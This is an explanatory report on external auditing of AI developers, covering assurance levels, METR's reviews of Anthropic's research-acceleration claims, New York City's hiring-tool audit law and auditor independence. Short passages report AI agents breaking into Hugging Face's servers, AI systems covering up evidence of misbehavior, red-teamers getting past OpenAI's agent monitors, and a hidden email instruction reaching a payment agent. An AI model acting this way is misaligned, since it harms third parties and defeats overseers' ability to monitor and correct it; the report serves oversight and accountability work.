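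Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Exceptions since then include METR's work with internal data at Anthropic in 2026.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The last column gives their expectations in January 2026:

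| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, the model's reasoning and output scores, and some internal documents | Private tests, a limited search for attacks, and interviews with key staff | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Gray-box access to key systems, samples of logs, safety documents, incident records and staff from several teams | Rerunning some company tests, extensive attacks, and comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
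| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data and any process or decision | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use, and review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and inspections of facilities at short notice | Hardware checks, several independent teams, and attacks on the monitoring tools themselves | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

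An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, but consider it better than self-assessment alone. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence she has gathered, but assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving her. At AAL-3, she takes little of this on trust. An AAL-4 audit is meant to convince even a rival government, for example when verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

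Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Several of the paper's contributors work at organizations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they stand to benefit from more demand for audits.

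### One claim at every level

Suppose the developer claims that fewer than 1% of prompt injections against its assistant succeed, and reports 12 successes in 2,000 attempts, or 0.6%. Allowing for chance, the true rate for attacks like these is probably below 0.97%, so the test narrowly supports the claim.

An auditor who accepts the report can check this arithmetic and see whether the developer described its attacks, grader and settings. At AAL-1, she also tries some attacks of her own but trusts most of the developer's account of its test.

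At AAL-2, the auditor reruns 400 of the attempts, chosen at random, and three succeed. If the true rate on these attacks were 5%, she would expect about 20 successes, so the developer almost certainly did not invent a low figure. But three successes in 400 are also compatible with a rate as high as 1.9%. The rerun is therefore better evidence that the developer was honest and competent than that the rate is within the 1% limit.

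Her team then chooses other tests, writing new attacks for this particular assistant, and 60 of 500 (12%) succeed. The developer's figure remains accurate for the developer's own attacks, but the bank can't treat it as the assistant's general failure rate. This step is probably the most likely to overturn such a claim, since attacks written for a particular system can succeed far more often, as they did in CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

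### Is the tested model the deployed one?

The auditor also has to confirm that customers get the model she tested. A provider might substitute a cheaper one to save money, or leave an old version running by mistake. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a way to check this from a service's text alone. The auditor sends ordinary requests and scores each reply with her own copy of the advertised model, which gives the probability of each piece of text. Unlikely text counts as surprising:

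z = (surprise of the reply − surprise expected from the advertised model) ÷ standard deviation of that surprise

Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The method corrects for much of this shift by adjusting one number, the model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are. It then counts the replies with a z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

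The researchers tested the method on services offering two models whose weights are public. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. It wrongly flagged each of 26 services that made no substitution no more than 6.9% of the time. In the other three comparisons, the substitute was an earlier release of the advertised model, and in one of them the method never detected it. The method would therefore be a poor way to check whether a developer had tested its newest version but left the previous one running.

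The method also requires the advertised model's weights, which most frontier developers keep secret. The auditor would have to run the comparison inside the developer's systems or compare digital fingerprints of the files. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that checks based only on text are weak against a determined provider. Output probabilities can reveal even minor version changes if the auditor has a reference copy. Secure hardware that can verify which software it is running offers the strongest protection. Even a perfect match would not show whether customers get the same filters and tools.

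### Deliberate deception

A dishonest developer could run many tests and publish only the best result. If the true success rate is 1.5%, a single test of 300 attempts has about a 17% chance of showing a rate below 1%, but with ten such tests, the chance that at least one does is about 85%.

An AAL-2 auditor might notice that the developer's logs include tests missing from the report. If the developer deleted those logs, she would need evidence harder to falsify, such as records of computing use showing far more testing than the report describes. At AAL-3 she would have such records and could question anyone involved. She could also send some attacks from ordinary customer accounts, in case the developer gives known auditors a more protected version of the system.

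At AAL-4, several teams would work separately, so that the developer couldn't mislead all of them by compromising one. They would inspect hardware for tampering and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a completely new method of evasion could still succeed. Even if the audit proved that the developer was honest, someone could later invent a more effective prompt injection.

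### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion drawn from treating one part as if it represented the whole, even if the finding about the part is correct. They describe four ways this error can happen.

"Portfolio blindness" occurs when an auditor examines only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system. Frontier developers also have research models, partner previews, customer-specific versions, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, the attack success rate might be 0.6% for the public assistant but 15% for an internal coding agent.

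"Configuration drift" happens when the model stays the same but its settings change. Suppose the auditor tests the bank's assistant when it can only summarize email, and the developer later lets it make payments. The attack success rate could stay at 0.6%, but each successful attack might now cost the bank money instead of producing a bad summary.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, which Brundage and colleagues call "non-compositional" safety. Suppose a bank has one agent that reads outside email but can't act, and another that makes payments but reads only internal notes. Both pass their tests. The bank then connects them, and a hidden instruction in an email reaches the payment agent through the first agent's summary. Testing parts separately can also overstate the risk, because strong controls may keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

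The last kind is a "boundary mismatch" in security, where a company might protect its public product well but its stored model weights badly. Thieves who took the weights could run the model without the product's filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen.

To avoid these errors, they want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, respond to events such as a new release, and monitor fast-changing settings continuously. A finding would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true.

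This plan works well for judging a developer's overall risk, but a broad audit may examine each product less closely. A bank that uses only one assistant may learn more from a thorough test of that assistant with the bank's own settings and documents. In either case, the auditor's report should name the systems and settings she did not examine. Desai warns that customers might otherwise mistake a narrow favorable finding for a wider endorsement.

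### An assurance framework tried on two systems

In January 2026, Kim and colleagues published a framework that outside professionals can use to assess AI systems in ordinary organizations, from the first idea to daily use. The assessors identify the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people it affects. They use a chart of who should be responsible for what at each stage, and an interview protocol with questions for each role. They also collect data, code and documents, then grade the system with the maturity matrix, the four-step rubric for process and outcomes. Finally, they use a report template to turn the grades into ratings and recommendations.

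The template lists 41 topics, each with one grade for process and one for outcomes. The worst grade determines the overall rating:

| Overall rating | When a system receives it |
|---|---|
| 1: Inadequate access | The assessors could not grade at least one topic |
| 2: Below baseline expectations | They graded everything, and at least one grade was "lagging" |
| 3: Meets the baseline but not best practice | The lowest grade was "basic" |
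| 4: Meets best practice | Every grade was "intermediate" or "industry-leading" |

A company therefore can't improve its rating by withholding bad evidence. But the rule is harsh. A system with one "lagging" grade out of 82 gets the same rating as a system with 82 "lagging" grades, so readers need to see the individual grades too.

In the first trial, the researchers interviewed four people who had worked on the document-tagging tool at the private firm. Leaders had pushed for the tool partly "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain", although there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team had not consulted future users enough. The tool did badly in testing, and the firm never deployed it. An assessment at the idea stage might have saved much of the cost of developing it.

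The second trial included interviews with seven people about the public agency's housing-allocation tool. One user wanted to know how the tool affected people later but had no way to get concrete information. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and some knowledge had been lost. The problems in both trials would be hard to detect from an accuracy score, which is a good reason to include interviews.

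The trials are weaker evidence for the framework as a whole. The researchers collected no data, performance records or documents in either trial, so they barely tested the part that grades outcomes. Under their own rules, both systems would probably have received the lowest rating, "inadequate access". They had also used the first interviews to design the maturity matrix, so the first trial was not an independent test of it. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the work.

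Six outside experts gave mostly favorable opinions of the framework after a short presentation, but they had not used it. One thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI. Another could not "fathom" any past employer submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams often know the business and the system better.

### Internal and external assurance compared

External auditors can seldom force a company to change. They can withhold a favorable conclusion, and a certifier can withdraw a certificate, but the effect depends on whether customers, regulators or the board care. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

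| | Internal assurance | External assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Potentially everything, including unreleased models | Whatever the company or the law allows, often only the public product |
| Independence | Limited, since the company employs the reviewers | Usually greater, though payment or fear of losing access can weaken it |
| Criteria | Often the company's own principles and targets, as well as laws and standards | Published laws and standards, or tests that the auditor chooses |
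| Timing | From the first design onward, and every day if necessary | Usually at fixed points, such as shortly before a release or once a year |
| Audience | Managers and the board | Customers, investors, regulators and sometimes the public |
| Power to force change | A risk team may be able to block a release, and internal audit can go to the board | An auditor can withhold approval or report a failure, but others usually have to act on it |

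## What happened when outsiders checked companies' figures?

In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal research data that outside evaluators of frontier developers rarely see. METR could reach a fairly specific conclusion about Anthropic but could not publish most of its best evidence. Researchers who studied New York City's law on hiring tools had little more than employers' public websites to work from, so they could publish everything they found but often could not tell whether an employer had broken the law.

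### Anthropic's February report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR thought Anthropic's survey of employees about their use of the model was poor evidence of the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. It also cited its earlier research on how inaccurately people answer such surveys. In a 2025 METR trial, for example, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer.

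Anthropic's summary also counted one missing answer as a "no". Such a mistake can have little effect. If a company reports that none of 16 employees thinks a model could replace a junior researcher, but one never answered, the correct result is none of 15. By the rule of three, the highest plausible share of "yes" answers among all staff rises only from 19% to 20%. The mistake matters more if a single "yes" would have led the company to investigate. Readers who see only the summary cannot find the mistake.

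The reasoning had a more serious gap. Anthropic had considered whether a model could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before then, which could also be dangerous.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Based on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A reviewer who had considered only whether the model was safe would have said yes and left a faulty survey in use for the next, more capable model.

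When Anthropic planned revisions to the report, METR reviewed those too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey, none of which the public could see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

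By August, the main issue had shifted from full automation to acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its internal research, though not yet to twice the speed it would have without AI.

METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

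The public statement may have been literally true, but a reader could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.4 or 1.5, and would not have learned that Anthropic thought the figure might already have passed 2. Passing 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a risk threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it defines as a doubling of the pace.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. The reviewers also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

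### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation, in which it measured the acceleration itself. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

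Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the outside reviewers could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to put many benchmarks on one scale. The basic idea is that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

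expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. When models get nearly everything right on one benchmark, harder ones can still distinguish between them. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have climbed this scale 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. For example, a rise from 10 points a year to 19 would give that ratio.

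| Estimate | Current pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with clear goals and answers). It would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or near 3 times. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR is uncertain how scores on Anthropic's benchmarks relate to more general ability, and it notes that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

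The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is hard to interpret. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, which would probably make 1.9 too high, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The 95% interval doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it reflects how scattered the data are, not whether the comparison is sound.

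Internal data changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the scores of public models alone could also mean that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding recent internal models makes that hard to believe and raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to about 1.9. An auditor who saw only released models could have calculated correctly and still missed a change that was under way.

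METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that they might do so soon.

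### What does "twice as fast" mean?

Much of the apparent disagreement between Anthropic and METR arose because they compared the current pace with different baselines. METR used the pace in an earlier period, while Anthropic, in August, used the pace it would have had at the same time without AI. The same data can produce different results under these two comparisons.

Suppose progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. AI then accounts for 0.72 of the 1.9 (80% of 0.9), and without it the pace would be 1.18 times the earlier one. AI is therefore making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.18). A company in this position could truthfully report both that its pace had nearly doubled and that AI was not close to doubling it.

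Anthropic's policy uses another baseline, the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the July 2026 version, under which the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice that rate and AI is a plausible cause. For example, if models usually gained 10 points a year but gained 12 a year during their best sustained stretch, a current pace of 19 points a year is 1.9 times the usual rate but only 1.6 times the fastest one. METR warns that its own baseline period may have been unusually slow, which would make its ratio too high.

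Surveys of researchers can produce much larger numbers. Cotra estimates that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by far more, for these reasons:

- Progress comes from better methods as well as from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
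- Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, and the supply of computing power is unchanged, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor. A factor of 2 to 3 in discoveries therefore requires a factor of 4 to 9 in labor.
- Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra's rough estimate is a factor of 10.

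Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. Their reports agree with the calculation, but this is weak evidence because METR criticized self-reports in May and different assumptions would change the result a great deal. Still, the calculation shows that "AI speeds up our research 12 times" and "AI has doubled our progress" could both be true of the same company.

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. Cotra concluded from the public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had written in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on the progress it expected from future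 models and on its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research |
| May | METR | Probably true, but the report did not adequately support it |
| August, public version | Anthropic | AI makes research significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
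| August, private version | Anthropic | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| Early November | Anthropic | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR | About twice the earlier pace, and the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| November 10 | Anthropic | It has met the threshold, because of the progress it expects |

Because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without withdrawing its August statement. The evidence was never precise enough to show whether the company was above or below 2, since METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Publishing the central estimate and the range in August would have avoided most of the confusion. It would also make sense for an early warning to take effect once a company thinks the true figure may plausibly have reached the threshold, because waiting for certainty defeats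 the purpose of a warning.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

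The published report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but outsiders cannot check the analysis behind this finding or METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

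Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, because details of how a developer improves its models are valuable to competitors, and publishing them could speed up the race that worries METR. But the redactions make the public rely on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal. METR also could not base that judgment on a number alone, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

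*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review for METR, examined another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether, but it made no redactions. But the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had seen far less that Anthropic might want to hide. A lack of redactions can therefore mean either that a company is open or that its reviewers saw little.

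A second team of outsiders could reduce this conflict by reading the unredacted report and publishing only whether they agree with it. They could catch mistakes in METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods, though readers would still have to trust the second team.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on published audit results rather than privileged access. The law, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

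The auditor calculates the impact ratio, each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The published summary must include the number of applicants, each group's rate and ratio, the data source, and the number of people whose group is unknown. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 5,000 applicants, this could exclude a group of up to 99 people.

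For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules define a group's rate as the share of its members who score above the median for everyone in the sample. This definition can hide a large difference at the top. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 applicants and the employer interviews the best 100:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | |
| Scored above the median | 312 (52%) | 188 (47%) | 0.90 |
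| Got an interview | 72 (12%) | 28 (7%) | 0.58 |

The employer would publish 0.90, although women were only 58% as likely as men to get an interview. The published figure may also cover other companies' applicants, because the rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling could hide a poor ratio at one of them.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although laws against discrimination still apply. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the law, say that legislators have mostly concentrated on auditors' independence and left audit procedures unspecified, so the quality of audits may vary.

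### The search for 391 employers' audits

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents required by the law, searching much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The study could not establish how many employers had broken the law, although these numbers look like widespread noncompliance. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, the tool's output must be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion that people reached from other evidence. If a recruiter gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight, the employer can decide that the law does not apply and does not have to tell anyone.

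A missing audit could therefore mean any of these things:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It uses one but has decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover it.
- It has published an audit in a place where the students did not find it.
- It uses a covered tool and has ignored the law.

The true rate of compliance depends on how many employers used covered tools, which nobody outside those companies knew. If 10% did, or about 39 employers, then 18 published audits would mean that 46% of them had complied with this part of the law. The rate would be 9% if half of employers used covered tools, and 100% if only those 18 did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which the absence of an audit cannot be treated as evidence of a violation.

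The same discretion makes the published audits harder to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. The tools' results may really have been that even across groups, but an employer with a poor result also has good reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it. If 40 employers ordered audits and the 15 with ratios below 0.8 didn't publish them, the public would see only the 25 good results.

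### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department properly.

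Complaints would be a poor measure of compliance even with a perfect helpline. Most applicants can't tell whether software scored them, so they depend on the employer's notice to tell them. An employer that ignores the law entirely and posts no notice is less likely to attract a complaint than one that posts a flawed notice.

The department had also reviewed the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, which raised the apparent rate of violations from 3% to at least 53%. The auditors' 17 cases are only potential violations, since the auditors faced some of the same uncertainty about coverage as Wright and colleagues. Still, a difference this large suggests that the department's count was low mostly because of how it had searched.

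The city could make missing audits much more informative by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short statement each year, listing the automated tools it uses in hiring and explaining why any of them fall outside the law. Not filing would be a clear violation, and inspectors could check a random sample of the explanations. Employers would have more paperwork, but the city could estimate what share of the tools covered by the law had been audited.

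### Do companies change anything afterwards?

Even a well-supported finding may have no effect. The largest attempt to measure what developers do with outside findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research center published in November 2026. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluations of frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations. They then narrowed these down and looked for public evidence of a response:

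| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may indicate a credible hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

Companies had documented an adequate response to 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings (14%). The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case led to binding action.

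The 86% of findings without a response includes any problems that companies fixed quietly, as well as those they ignored. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. Some companies have a legitimate reason to stay quiet, because describing a repair can help attackers find systems that still lack it. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems without a response, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%.

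However, outsiders cannot verify a repair that a company keeps secret, or plan their next tests around it. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research tried to get past the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses in the system as it had existed up to July 21. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected the version in use, but that METR had not verified this. Most findings in the Belfer Center's collection received less of a reply.

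Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A modest version could require the developer to answer each serious finding by a deadline and the evaluator to repeat the test after any repair. Both could publish the dates and the result while keeping the technical details private.

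### The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, METR also carried out what it calls a "brief independent investigation" of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Investigating a real incident has a major advantage over a safety test, because nobody has to argue about whether the agents could do such a thing or whether the conditions were realistic.

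The remaining questions are why they did it and how likely they are to do it again. On July 28, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of AI misbehavior. It covers the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. These matters are easier to settle before an incident. According to the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, the company was still writing its rules while METR investigated.

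Rerunning an episode can help explain it. Suppose investigators restart a group of agents 50 times from the moment before a break-in, and the agents attack in 10 of the reruns. The attack rate for that situation is 20%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 33%, so the break-in was neither a freak event nor inevitable. The investigators can then change the instructions or tools to see what lowers the rate. But to forecast the rate of attacks in ordinary use, they would also need to know how often agents get into similar situations.

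Investigators also depend on records that survive the incident. In October, METR warned that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and urged companies to protect their agent-logging tools as critical security infrastructure. A log that an agent can edit is weak evidence of what the agent did. Companies can reduce this risk by sending a copy of the log to a system the agents cannot reach, but they have to set this up before anything goes wrong.

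## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor?

The company being audited usually chooses the outside auditor, agrees on the scope and, in commercial audits, pays the fee. An auditor who wants to be rehired the next year therefore has a reason to be lenient when a judgment could go either way.

A company can also get the result it wants without corrupting an auditor. Suppose five honest audit firms judge a borderline system independently, and each has a 30% chance of passing it. If the company asks all five for an informal view before it signs a contract, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one that will pass the system. The public then sees the favorable opinion but doesn't learn that the company consulted other firms.

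### Enron and Wirecard

Financial auditors have struggled with this conflict for much longer. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing far more than the audit fee if it argued with Enron over the accounts. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, and its staff had permanent offices in Enron's building.

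The campaign group Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, cites Andersen's collapse as a sign of how much auditors have to lose by approving false accounts. But Andersen had just as much to lose when it approved Enron's false accounts. The partners who looked after Enron gained from keeping the client, while the whole firm bore the risk.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It stops auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit, and makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. If an auditor takes a top finance job at a client within a year of working on its audit, the audit firm can't audit that client. The act also created a board that inspects audit firms and gets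 most of its money from fees on listed companies.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of checking directly with a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. Public supervision also failed, as Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned bets against Wirecard's shares in 2019 and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who were investigating the company.

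Enron mainly shows how fees can compromise an auditor's judgment, while Wirecard mainly shows the danger of relying on evidence the client controls. An AI auditor should therefore get some of its evidence from sources the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's records of computing use.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start work, and other professionals to review the quality of their assessments. A reader who learns that an auditor also earns consulting fees from the developer knows to be careful, but can't tell whether the fees changed the result.

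Cooling-off periods stop people from auditing controls they recently designed, or from moving straight from the audit team to a well-paid job at the client. They are hard to apply in AI because few people have the necessary skills, and many of those who do have worked for a developer.

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors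 were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. An inspector can also recheck a chimney with an instrument, while two competent teams may disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous. But frontier developers could copy the arrangement fairly easily by each paying into a fund and having someone else choose the auditor.

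METR avoids the payment problem by not taking money from AI companies for its evaluations, although developers have given it free use of their models. It still depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked its last report could decline to invite it back.

Accreditation, in which an outside body confirms that an auditor is competent and impartial, would exclude the least qualified firms. It could also exclude small research groups that know a lot about models but have never gone through professional licensing.

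Finally, a public body could check auditors by redoing some of their audits. If it redid a random 10% of all audits, an auditor who did ten careless audits a year would have about a 65% chance of having at least one redone (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This could strongly deter carelessness if the penalty were losing the right to audit.

Such a body must itself be independent, especially from politicians. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI safety center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center, CAISSI (evidently the renamed CAISI), is an independent division of the Commerce Department. A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's fees, but it may come under pressure to favor a company the government likes or to find fault with one it dislikes.

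### What the rules require

None of the main American and European rules combines a named metric with a numerical target:

| Rule | Who has to do what | Metric | Target | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies have promised to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | None | None, apart from deadlines | Required but not defined |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers need a yearly outside audit from January 1, 2028 | None | Developers set their own thresholds | No financial interest in each other, and no pay tied to results |
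| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors must register, but SB 813 doesn't make anyone hire one | Auditors who want state approval propose their own | None | The state must write criteria by January 1, 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies how to license auditors | None | None | Left for a later law |
| EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk systems check them before sale, usually by themselves | Makers choose and declare their own | An "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness | Strict, but only for the outside assessors that some systems need |

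### The White House Accord

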